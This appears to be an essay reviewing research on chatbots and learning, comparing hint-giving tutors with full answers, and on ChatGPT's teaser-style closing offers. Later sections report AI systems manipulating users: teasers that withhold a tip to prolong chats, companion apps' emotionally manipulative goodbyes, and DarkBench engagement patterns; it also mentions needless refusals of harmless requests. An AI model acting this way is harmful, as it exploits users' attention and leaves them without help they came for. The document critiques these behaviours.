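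The researchers measured three kinds of mental load. Extraneous load comes from the way the material is presented, intrinsic load from the difficulty of the subject, and germane load from the effort of building an understanding of it. All three were lower with ChatGPT. Lower extraneous load usually helps students, but the drop in germane load may help explain the weaker reasoning. The two groups could have read different facts, so this study, unlike Melumad and Yun's, can't separate the effect of a summary from the effect of its content.

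*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) studied learning over a longer period of eight days. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day learning about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google, and kept a diary of how they did it. The Google group added "-ai" to every query to block AI Overviews. On a final test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 points and the Google group 12.86. That difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers report a p-value of 0.069, which appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.14. Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of the 40 in the Google group completed the study, so the people left in each group may not have been comparable.

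The diaries tell more about how people learned:

| Share of diary entries that mention | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing without a specific need in mind | 9% | 44% |
| Judging information by its credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Checking a claim against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Taking away a product such as a meal plan or grocery list | 47% | 6% |
| Ending satisfied | 88% | 89% |

These figures fit the proposed mechanism, because ChatGPT users reported doing much less of the work that Melumad and Yun think produces learning. They were satisfied just as often at the end of their sessions. One of them asked how much carbohydrate, protein and fat a balanced meal needs, got a meal plan, and intended to keep using ChatGPT for meal plans after the study. That may be a good outcome for someone who only wants to eat better, but it's a poor one for someone who wants to be able to plan meals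 alone.

Some of the gap in learning may have come from the content each group saw. After the eight days, 57 percent of the ChatGPT group and 95 percent of the Google group correctly answered a question about a nutrition label, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand. ChatGPT users complained in their diaries that they had seen no real labels. Mittal and colleagues compared the groups on each multiple-choice question separately, so a gap or two could have appeared by chance. But if this one is real, it's a separate reason chatbots might teach less, and developers could fix it by having the chatbot show a few labels.

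*Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026) reports the clearest contrary result. The researchers expected chatbot users to do worse than search users but found no difference. They had 194 people look into one of four familiar debates, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research, and explained their own position. Afterwards, chatbot users listed an average of 2.77 arguments they hadn't given before, and search users listed 2.58. Their reasoning scores were 2.82 and 2.85 out of 4, respectively. The two groups also rated their own learning almost equally, unlike those in Melumad and Yun's experiments.

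This study was much smaller. Its standard errors are consistent with chatbot users having gained anywhere from about 0.4 fewer arguments than search users to about 0.8 more, so it could have missed a modest disadvantage for chatbot users. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen acknowledge that participants may have had little to learn because the topics were well known. For example, most adults have already heard that school uniforms save parents money and that teenagers dislike them.

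The chatbot users also spent longer on the task, about eight minutes compared with five and a half, whereas in Melumad and Yun's experiments they spent less time. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen suggest that the chatbot may have been more engaging, or that its long responses may have taken a while to read. If summaries teach less because people spend less time on them, there was no reason to expect a disadvantage in this study. If people learn by combining sources themselves, chatbot users should have learned less per minute, and they did, at roughly 0.35 new arguments a minute compared with 0.47. The comparison is crude, though, because people run out of arguments or get tired of typing them.

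### Do links beside the summary help?

Melumad and Yun tested whether providing sources with the summary would help, using a specialised version of GPT that showed live web links alongside its answers. Melumad reports that once people had the summary, they weren't motivated to explore the original sources, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used ordinary Google. This is consistent with how rarely people click on the links in Google's AI Overviews.

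Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, got a more encouraging result by giving students a chatbot and a search engine in separate browser tabs. They randomly assigned 96 vocational college students to three groups of 32, which used ChatGPT alone, Bing alone, or both. Students had up to 20 minutes to answer a question about an online shop's after-sales policy using conflicting information, then 10 minutes for a similar problem with the same tools. The researchers told all the students to check relevant claims, and tracked their eye movements to measure how much attention they gave to signs of where information came from, such as dates and publishers.

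| | ChatGPT only | Search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the two tasks | 24.2 min | 29.1 min | 26.8 min |
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Students who tried to check a claim against a second source | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Students who revised their answer | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Trust in the tools for the task, out of 5 | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
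| Average score on the second problem | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

The students who had only ChatGPT trusted it most and scored lowest, but the comparison isn't quite fair to them. They couldn't open outside web pages, so they could check an answer only by asking ChatGPT for a second source. The graders also gave marks for the quality of sources, so a student could lose points despite understanding the problem just as well.

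The comparison between the other two groups is more informative because both could open any page they wanted. Students who also had ChatGPT finished more than two minutes sooner, spent a somewhat larger share of their time on source information and scored about five points higher. For them, a ready answer didn't end the inquiry. However, they still had ChatGPT and Bing for the second problem, so the score reflects what they can do with those tools rather than what they would know without them.

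The results may differ from those of Melumad and Yun's experiment with links because the instructions differed. Ma's students were given a problem with conflicting evidence and told to check it, while Melumad and Yun's participants only had to advise a friend about tomatoes and had little reason to open a link once they'd read a plausible answer. Ma and colleagues warn that the students' checking doesn't show what people would do unprompted. Their study had no group that used both tools without the instruction, so we can't tell how much of the checking was due to the instruction.

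Studies of everyday browsing don't settle the matter. Gholami and colleagues found that people visited a broader range of websites after they began using language models, but London Business School's *How Gen AI is changing online consumer behaviour* reports research by Padilla and colleagues in which people visited considerably fewer. Either pattern could occur even if nobody read the sources behind a particular answer.

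Yun suggests classroom assignments that give students a reason to keep reading. New Mexico State University quotes him as wanting students to compare independent sources and write memos that combine several of them, which restores some of the work that a summary removes. Melumad plans to test whether AI tools can do something similar by adding "healthy frictions", small obstacles that make learners do more of the work themselves.

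## Practising with full answers or with hints

A tutor that gives hints instead of answers adds this kind of friction. Educators call help "scaffolding" when a tutor fits it to what a learner can't yet do alone and withdraws it as the learner improves. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested a simple version on nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*).

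About fifty maths classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on their own, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem tested the same idea as a practice problem. Practice and exam scores both counted towards grades, so pupils had a reason to get the practice answers right by any means available.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had laptops with a plain chat window running on OpenAI's GPT-4, which was told to tutor the pupil but also to follow the pupil's requests carefully. The remaining classes had the same window, but GPT-4 had much longer instructions, including the solution to each problem, a teacher-compiled list of common mistakes, and an order never to give the full solution.

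In one problem, pupils had to find the line through the point (-2, 3) parallel to 2x - 3y + 5 = 0. If a pupil asked for the answer, the plain chat would typically write it out. The hint tutor was instructed to give as little information as possible at first, and more if the pupil still struggled. It was to start by asking what the pupil had done so far and where they were stuck. If the pupil hadn't started, it was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the pupil thought the slope was 2 (it is 2/3), it was to warn them that the equation wasn't yet in the right form to read off the slope.

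| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| Plain GPT-4 chat | 42 | 27 |
| GPT-4 with hints | 65 | 32 |

Scores are out of 100. Each chat group's score in the table is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the chat.

Pupils with the plain chat scored 48 percent higher in practice than those with only a textbook, but 17 percent lower in the exam. Pupils given hints scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice and about the same in the exam, where the data are compatible with anything from a loss of three points to a gain of two.

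Only the hint tutor had the correct solutions, so the two chats differed in more than their hints. When the researchers repeatedly asked the plain chat "What is the answer?", it was right only 51 percent of the time. Its mistakes could have caused the poor exam results, but Bastani and colleagues think the main cause was copying. Where the chat made more logical errors on a practice problem, pupils scored lower on that problem but not detectably lower on the matching exam problem. Pupils should have been able to catch arithmetic errors, yet these lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did. This suggests that many pupils weren't reading the solutions.

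This evidence is only moderately strong. Taken at face value, the researchers' estimates imply that about two thirds of the exam loss would have occurred even if the chat had always been right, but that part on its own could be due to chance. Current models would rarely get these problems wrong, so whether correct answers do any harm matters more now.

Pupils were also poor judges of how the tools affected them. Those with the plain chat didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the hint tutor thought they had done significantly better. Melumad and Yun's participants did rate their learning lower after reading a chatbot's summary, but a developer can't count on learners to notice when answers reduce their learning.

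### Correct answers on request

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first two, people worked on fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" could get a correct answer at once. People's pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved.

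In the first experiment, 354 participants worked through 12 problems of increasing difficulty, including the cook's subtraction, 5/6 minus 1/3. Some used an AI assistant in a sidebar, and the rest worked without AI. The first group then lost access to the assistant, and everyone did three more problems alone. On average, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked without it solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

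The exclusion rule makes this result hard to trust. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, it dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

If the same share of the AI group couldn't do fractions and solved none of the final problems, leaving them out would have raised the group's average from 0.57 to about 0.75, eliminating the difference. That is an extreme case, but it shows that we can't conclude much from the first experiment alone.

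Liu and colleagues acknowledge the flaw, and they designed their second experiment, with 667 people, to avoid it. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who got none right. This time they excluded similar shares of both groups, about 12 and 13 percent. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost something.

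The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the better design, the AI group was still less accurate, but the gap was about a third of its original size, and the evidence that AI users gave up more often was much weaker.

Afterwards, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant.

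| Group in the second experiment | People | Solved | Skipped | Change in share solved since the three easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly for answers | 189 | 0.65 | 0.13 | -0.11 |
| Used AI for hints or clarifications | 82 | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 37 | 0.89 | 0.07 | +0.11 |
| Control group, without AI | 277 | 0.77 | 0.07 | +0.01 |

People who took hints solved 0.11 more of the final problems than people who took answers, but both groups chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so differences between the people could explain the gap. The 37 people who ignored the assistant solved 0.12 more of the final problems than the control group, though they practised in much the same way, without help from AI. The assistant can hardly have caused that, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. All the groups had done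 about equally well on the three easy problems, but that doesn't show they would work equally hard on difficult ones.

Another weakness is that the two groups got different instructions. The researchers encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and told the AI group to feel free to ask for hints, answers or solutions. Being told to work carefully could explain some of the control group's advantage.

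In both groups, anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution on the screen. The experiments therefore compare getting an answer on request with getting it after an attempt. They aren't evidence that a learner should never see a full solution.

In the third experiment, 201 people answered questions about pairs of short texts, taken from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admissions test. They did five questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. On those three, the AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%. The AI group also skipped more questions, 8% compared with 1%, when the researchers counted answers given in under five seconds as skips. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

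This result is more likely due to people trying less hard once the assistant was gone than to a lack of practice, since five questions won't make an adult a much better reader. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. A more mundane explanation is that people on a fixed fee saw no reason to read carefully after losing a tool that did the reading for them.

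Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems came straight after access to the assistant ended. The effect could be gone by the next day or build up over months of use. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether a tutor that asks questions instead of giving answers would avoid the effect.

### Tutors in ordinary courses

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 lasted much longer and had very different results. We can't learn anything about hints from them without knowing whether each tutor withheld answers and whether students used it.

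*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a study of 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone, run by Google's LearnLM team and an organisation called Fab AI. Half the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half their maths lessons for eight weeks. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the goal, had students work with Gemini in pairs, then led a discussion and summarised the main points. Students in these classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than those in ordinary lessons, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The uncertainty is large, with plausible values from 0.03 to 0.49.

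Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1 percent of its messages and asked a guiding question in 76.4 percent. About 69 percent of students reached the 12 hours of use that the researchers had requested, and students focused on getting direct answers in only 5 percent of conversations.

The trial shows that a tutor of this kind can be part of a successful lesson, but it doesn't show that hints made the lesson successful, because the ordinary classrooms also lacked Gemini, the tablets or computers, and the lesson format built around them. Students who were already good at maths gained more. If the trend is a straight line, a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06.

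*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied pupils with low maths scores in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. In randomly chosen grades, pupils spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, and had access to its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asked guiding questions and withheld answers. The programme raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year compared with the usual remedial lessons. This gain is similar to what one would expect from earlier research on Khan Academy without AI.

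For pupils who took part for the whole of the second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14. Sal Khan, who founded the platform, tells readers of *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* to anchor on that figure. This larger figure is a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect on pupils who stay in it, but those pupils got the exercises and the Khanmigo tutor together, so it isn't evidence that Khanmigo helped.

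Judging by message records from the second year, Khanmigo seems to have had little chance to help. Although 96 percent of pupils sent it at least one message, the median pupil contacted it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 39.4 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, which might show minimal effort or might just result from Khanmigo asking so many questions. One pupil, asked about a rectangle's rows and columns, demanded the answer, saying that the problem was already marked wrong and there was no point in doing it again.

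Perhaps pupils avoided Khanmigo because it wouldn't give answers, but they might also have ignored one that did. The trial didn't test this, since no group had such a version. Usage didn't noticeably change after Khan Academy made the tutor easier to reach in January 2026 by having the chat open automatically. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for keen students who want a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

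Withholding answers doesn't always drive pupils away. In the Turkish school, pupils sent more messages to the hint tutor than to the plain chat, and the number grew over the four sessions. They also spent 13 percent more time with it. One difference is that their practice scores counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason not to give up.

Another solution is to start the conversation for the pupil. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a study in which Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi did this in five British secondary schools. When a pupil's answer revealed a misconception, the platform opened a chat. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and could rewrite it. Pupils who got this help solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for pupils who had chatted only with human tutors.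 Because the study had 165 pupils and a person approved each message, it provides little evidence of what the AI would do alone.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested structured AI help on more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in the same Tennessee district. After a mistake, pupils with AI help were more likely to get the next attempt right than pupils using ordinary practice software, but they worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. On a test a week later, the best evidence of a benefit was a marginally significant gain on practised material when the program combined AI help with a rule that pupils master each step before moving on. Getting the next attempt right is therefore a poor guide to what a pupil will remember, much as practice scores were in Turkey.

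The worst results came from a large public university in the United States. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors there. This was a different team from the one that ran the fraction experiments. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the university's online learning system by 0.90. Across all courses, the estimated drop in grades was 0.29, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker. Losses appeared to be larger for students whose parents hadn't been to university.

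These researchers suggest that the tutor may have reduced students' engagement with existing learning activities. Students may also have been less active in the online system because they did some of their work with the tutor instead, but if so, the tutor seems to have been a poor substitute, given their lower grades. The trial compared having a tutor with not having one, so it can't show whether a different style of answering would have prevented the lower grades. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the trial with a study in which a little maths practice with AI may have helped struggling middle-school pupils.

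### Studies in which freely available help worked

Several experiments found that students learned more when they could ask an AI whatever they liked. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. On a later test without AI, those who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and the advantage lasted at least a week. Using AI hardly changed the quality of their essays.

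The students were learning different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Turkish one. Reading a good answer about what causes inflation teaches someone at least part of what they wanted to know, but copying the equation of a line gives them no practice in finding one. If this is the reason, full answers should do more harm when the user needs to practise a method than when they need to know a fact.

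Making learners wait for help can also lower their scores. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with a textbook alone or with a textbook and an AI tutor. Some of the students with a tutor had to read on their own before they could use it. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait. The restriction delayed all help, including explanations, so the study doesn't show whether holding back only the solution to a practice problem would lower scores.

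*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial with 7,200 students in which instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Students learned more, with no change in their course activity or satisfaction. The instructors built many different tools, so the average result doesn't show whether hints or full answers work better. It does suggest that someone who knows the course can often choose well.

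Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are more favourable to AI than the Turkish experiment. Voinea and colleagues cite four from 2025 that found moderate to large average gains in achievement and knowledge. They also warn that most of the pooled studies lasted only weeks and had no follow-up tests, and that outcomes were measured very differently across studies. The choice of measure can reverse a result. In Turkey, the plain chat raised practice scores but lowered exam scores.

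Another meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no reliable difference in benefit between tasks in which students acquired knowledge and tasks in which they solved problems, though the estimated benefit was slightly larger for solving problems. This counts somewhat against the idea that answers harm the practice of a method more than the learning of facts. But it is only indirect evidence, because comparing task types doesn't separate tutors that gave answers from tutors that gave hints.

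### When the user wants a result

Nearly all of these studies measured what people could do later without AI. Many users of an assistant don't care about that, and for them a tutor that withholds answers is paternalistic and wasteful. If the cook asked the Turkish hint tutor for 5/6 minus 1/3, its instructions would require it to ask to see the cook's work and refuse to give the full solution, however often the cook asked. The cook would lose several minutes to a lesson they didn't want.

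Liu and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection. They grant that fractions and reading may look like tasks one can leave to a machine, but argue that people need these skills before they can learn algebra or reason critically. That's a good reason to have a twelve-year-old practise, but a weaker one to withhold an answer from an adult who has no plans to learn algebra. A lower score on three later problems is a loss only for someone who wants to be able to solve them. The adults in the experiments got the same fee whatever they did, so typing "answer?" was a sensible way to finish.

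A better reply is that the user's own aim should decide. Holding back the answer from a pupil who wants to pass tomorrow's test helps the pupil do what they want to do, so it isn't paternalistic. The same is true of a coach who makes a runner finish the last lap, if the runner hired the coach for that.

The principle is harder to apply when a person's request conflicts with their aim. The Tennessee pupil who demanded the answer may still have wanted to pass maths. A school can settle the matter for its pupils by choosing a tutor that gives only hints. A general assistant has no such authority over an adult, and a worksheet pasted into the chat could come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher making an answer key.

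The Turkish pupils didn't realise that the plain chat was doing them no good, so some learners will ask for answers even when hints would serve them better. Giving hints only on request would be simplest, but it would miss these learners. An assistant could mention once that trying the first step alone is better preparation for a test, and then do what the user asks. Neither the Turkish nor the Tennessee trial tested this.

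A wrong guess about what the user needs is also easier to correct when the assistant has given a hint. A cook who gets a hint knows immediately that something is wrong and can ask again, while a pupil who gets a full answer may not find out until the exam. This favours hints when there are signs that someone is studying. Without such signs, the choice depends on how many users are learners. Chatterji and colleagues found that requests for tutoring or teaching made up only about a tenth of messages to ChatGPT, so giving everyone hints by default would mostly slow down people who aren't preparing for a test.

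## ChatGPT's closing offers and teasers

In March 2026, users complained that ChatGPT was leaving information out of its answers and then offering to reveal it. A tutor who gives a hint also leaves out part of an answer, but does so to let the pupil work it out.

### From offers to teasers

ChatGPT used to end many responses with a question that began "Would you like". PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (11 March 2026) gives an example, an offer to explain how Tailscale, a networking program, could work with the writer's Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The writer returned to ChatGPT after months with rival chatbots and was relieved to find that these questions had stopped.

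Other users had already noticed teasers, closing offers that hint at withheld content to make the user ask for it. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a Reddit discussion from 7 March in which people shared examples. One user had asked about wolf cuts, a shaggy 1970s-inspired hairstyle. The response ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts" that could ruin the haircut, especially for that user's type of hair, but it didn't name the mistake.

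Adrian Wallbank, who works on academic development at Oxford Brookes University, describes a similar progression in *‘If you like, I can….?’* (2026). He lists "Would you like me to...?", then "If you like, I can...", and more recently offers which add that the topic is "actually really interesting". He writes about AI tools in general and gives no dates, so his list doesn't show exactly when ChatGPT changed.

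The complaints came four days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. In the launch post, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI promised fewer "dead ends", by which it mainly meant needless refusals, though in hindsight the promise can look like a plan to keep conversations going. In its example, a user asks for help calculating the path of an arrow shot over a very long distance. The older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, starts with a long explanation of what it won't calculate, while the newer one gives a formula and asks about the bow and the distance. Refusing a harmless request stops an inquiry without settling it, so OpenAI had a good reason to remove such dead ends whatever it thought about closing offers.

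The same post includes two sample answers to a user who asks which signing of the 2025–26 baseball off-season was the biggest, and why it matters for the sport's long-term outlook. GPT-5.2 ends by offering to explain whether the deal improves competitive balance "or quietly undermines it". GPT-5.3 ends by offering to explain why the off-season "felt quieter than expected", which it calls an interesting signal about the sport's next phase. OpenAI presented the second answer as the better one and didn't comment on its ending, so it probably saw nothing wrong with the ending. GPT-5.2's answer suggests that the style predates GPT-5.3, though a single example can't show how common it was.

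GPT-5.2 had also picked the wrong player, whose contract dated from the previous off-season. A user who accepted its offer would have learned more about the wrong deal. A closing offer can prolong a conversation without giving the user any reason to doubt the answer above it.

On 16 March, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that, according to its *Model Release Notes*, "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing". OpenAI gave the examples "If you want...", "You'll never believe..." and "I can tell you these three things that...". It didn't say how common such phrases had been, how far the update reduced them or what had caused them. The notes through 18 August cover several newer models, up to GPT-5.6, and list changes such as fewer overly long responses. They include nothing about how responses end, so it's unclear from them whether the improvement lasted.

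### How a teaser makes people curious

Psychologists often explain curiosity as a response to an information gap, an idea that George Loewenstein set out in 1994. People become curious when they notice that they don't know something they want to know. A user who has just read a page of advice on wolf cuts may be satisfied with it. After the teaser, the same user knows that stylists make a mistake that could affect their hair, but not what it is. They now have a new question, and they can get the answer by typing "yes".

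ChatGPT could have closed this gap by naming the mistake, which would have taken about as many words as hinting at it. There may not have been a particular mistake to name. A language model writes the teaser before the tip, so the tip may not be worth asking for.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested a similar message in a study of what happens when users say goodbye to companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. The researchers then had everyone send a goodbye message and randomly varied the reply. Afterwards people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

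| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent, on average | Further time spent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?", with a plea to stay | 0.9 | 42 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
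| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.6 | 98 seconds |

The reply that hinted at something unsaid kept people talking longest, without pleading or threats. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues compared this reply with an ordinary goodbye. People who got the hint rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 for the others. Both groups rated how enjoyable it would be to continue at about 57. The effect was the same after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on people growing attached to Jessie.

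These ratings measure how people felt just after reading the reply, so they don't show whether what Jessie said next was worth staying for. Some people might have been happy to keep talking, since the researchers had told them to say goodbye, but this was equally true of those who got a friendly goodbye, and most of them left.

### Pressure to stay in companion apps

The researchers took the replies in this experiment from six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, and they ran 200 of these conversations on each app. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

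In five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz, and was 31 percent for Replika. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About one in six manipulative replies tempted the user with something they would miss by leaving.

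These rates don't apply to ChatGPT. De Freitas and colleagues deliberately chose apps that sell a relationship, and a ChatGPT teaser comes at the end of an answer, often before the user has shown any wish to leave. Their finding that an unfinished hint alone can make people send more messages is still relevant.

In a last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and imagined they were using the app. Those who read the clingy or coercive replies were much more likely to say they would stop using it or warn others about it. Those who read "one more thing" found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but weren't noticeably more inclined to leave or complain. The researchers worry that such hints can therefore escape scrutiny. ChatGPT's teasers soon drew scrutiny, perhaps because users saw them repeatedly, while the participants saw only one.

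Some people who use ordinary chatbots for emotional support also find it hard to end a conversation. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 such people in the United States through interviews, diaries and focus groups. One complained that every chat ended with a series of questions. Another told the chatbot to stop asking questions, and it sent another message saying it wouldn't bother them any more. A third said that the constant questions "really made me spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist resolved the problem. Even a good follow-up question can harm someone who is already overthinking.

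### Suggestive endings as a spur to thinking

Two years before the complaints about ChatGPT, a researcher in Japan proposed using something close to a teaser to make people think harder. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* (2024) compares it to the cliffhanger at the end of a television episode. The idea was that a complete answer discourages further questions, so the chatbot should leave something open to invite them.

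The researcher recruited 300 people online in August 2023 and analysed results from 282. Participants had to form an opinion on three debating topics, such as whether restaurants should offer doggy bags, and imagine that their view would influence city policy. They could ask a GPT-3.5 chatbot as many questions as they liked. The researcher randomly assigned them to different versions of the chatbot, which gave the same overview of the topic but ended it differently.

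The plain version added nothing, and another added one-line summaries of a supporter's and an opponent's opinion. The suggestive version added only that some kinds of people would be in favour and others against "for a certain reason", without giving the reason. On doggy bags, for instance, it might have added that some restaurant owners would object. The researcher's team then counted how many of the known perspectives on the topic each person covered in their written opinion.

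| Ending of the first answer | Time per topic | Questions asked | Share of known perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 9.4 min | about 3.5 | 42.1% |
| Summaries of two opinions | 8.9 min | about 3.5 | 47.1% |
| Hint that opinions differ | 11.3 min | 4.3 | 47.0% |

People who got the hint asked more questions, wrote longer opinions and covered more perspectives than the plain group. People who got summaries did not do clearly better than the plain group. The researcher therefore concludes that suggestive endings encourage people to consider a decision from several sides, but that the summaries did not.

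The averages don't support that contrast. People who got the summaries covered just as many perspectives as those who got the hint, and finished each topic about two and a half minutes sooner. The gap between the summary group and the plain group could be due to chance, but the evidence that the hint helped is only slightly stronger, which is no reason to think it worked better than the summaries. If both endings help equally, most users would be better off with the summaries, which include the information.

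Some evidence supports the other side. When asked how they had reached their opinions, 63 percent of the hint group described considering several perspectives, compared with 52 percent of the summary group and 35 percent of the plain group. One person who got the summaries wrote that most of the chatbot's information was usable as it was. The researcher suspects that the summaries made people feel they knew enough, which would be a form of premature closure. These percentages don't measure how carefully people weighed the perspectives.

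A fourth version gave the same hint along with links to the opinions. The people who used it clicked on links more often than they typed. They also asked the most questions, about 5 per topic, so a company that judged the four versions by the number of questions would have chosen this one. But their opinions didn't clearly cover more perspectives than the plain group's, and some said they used the links only to find support for a view they already held.

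The hint appeared only once per topic, and nearly half of the participants had never used a chatbot to look something up. People who see a hint under every answer, as ChatGPT users did, might soon ignore or resent it. The study's hint told people that a question had two sides, which is worth knowing even if they ask nothing further. The wolf cut hint, about "one very specific mistake", is useless to anyone who doesn't learn what the mistake is.

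### How researchers classify the behaviour

Researchers on manipulative design use the term "dark patterns" for features that steer people into doing things they might not otherwise do, such as a website hiding the button for cancelling a subscription. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, apply the term to chatbots. (This is a different team from the one that studied how households search after adopting ChatGPT.) One of their eleven patterns is "interaction padding", which covers overly long responses and excessive follow-up questions that prolong a conversation. Their definition includes effects that arise by accident in training as well as intended ones.

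The researchers interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, and showed them two responses for each pattern, one that used it and one that didn't. In the padding scenario, a programmer asks for a concise explanation of what is wrong with a loop, without full code. Of the 34 participants, 19 thought the padded response was manipulative, compared with 31 for a response that slipped in product recommendations. One person called the padded answer "pointless" and a waste of time. Others took its length as a sign of thoroughness, or saw no problem because it answered the question correctly.

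The interviewers asked every time whether anything felt manipulative, so people probably noticed more than they would have in ordinary use. The scenario also combined a long explanation with closing questions, so we can't tell how people would have reacted to the questions alone. Shi and colleagues don't specify how many offers are "excessive" or which ones a user might want, so readers have to judge the hardest part of the classification themselves.

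*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test chatbots for six dark patterns. One of these, "user retention", means fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is, so a model could end every response with a teaser and still get a perfect score on it. On average, 14 models showed user retention in 77 percent of the relevant conversations, from 41 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 percent for Llama 3 70B. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke the behaviour, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 77 percent is not an estimate of how often people encounter it today.

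### What OpenAI says it wants

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that its goal "isn't to hold your attention". It says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The wolf-cut response failed by that standard, because someone who came for haircut advice and left without hearing about a mistake that could ruin the cut hadn't got what they came for.

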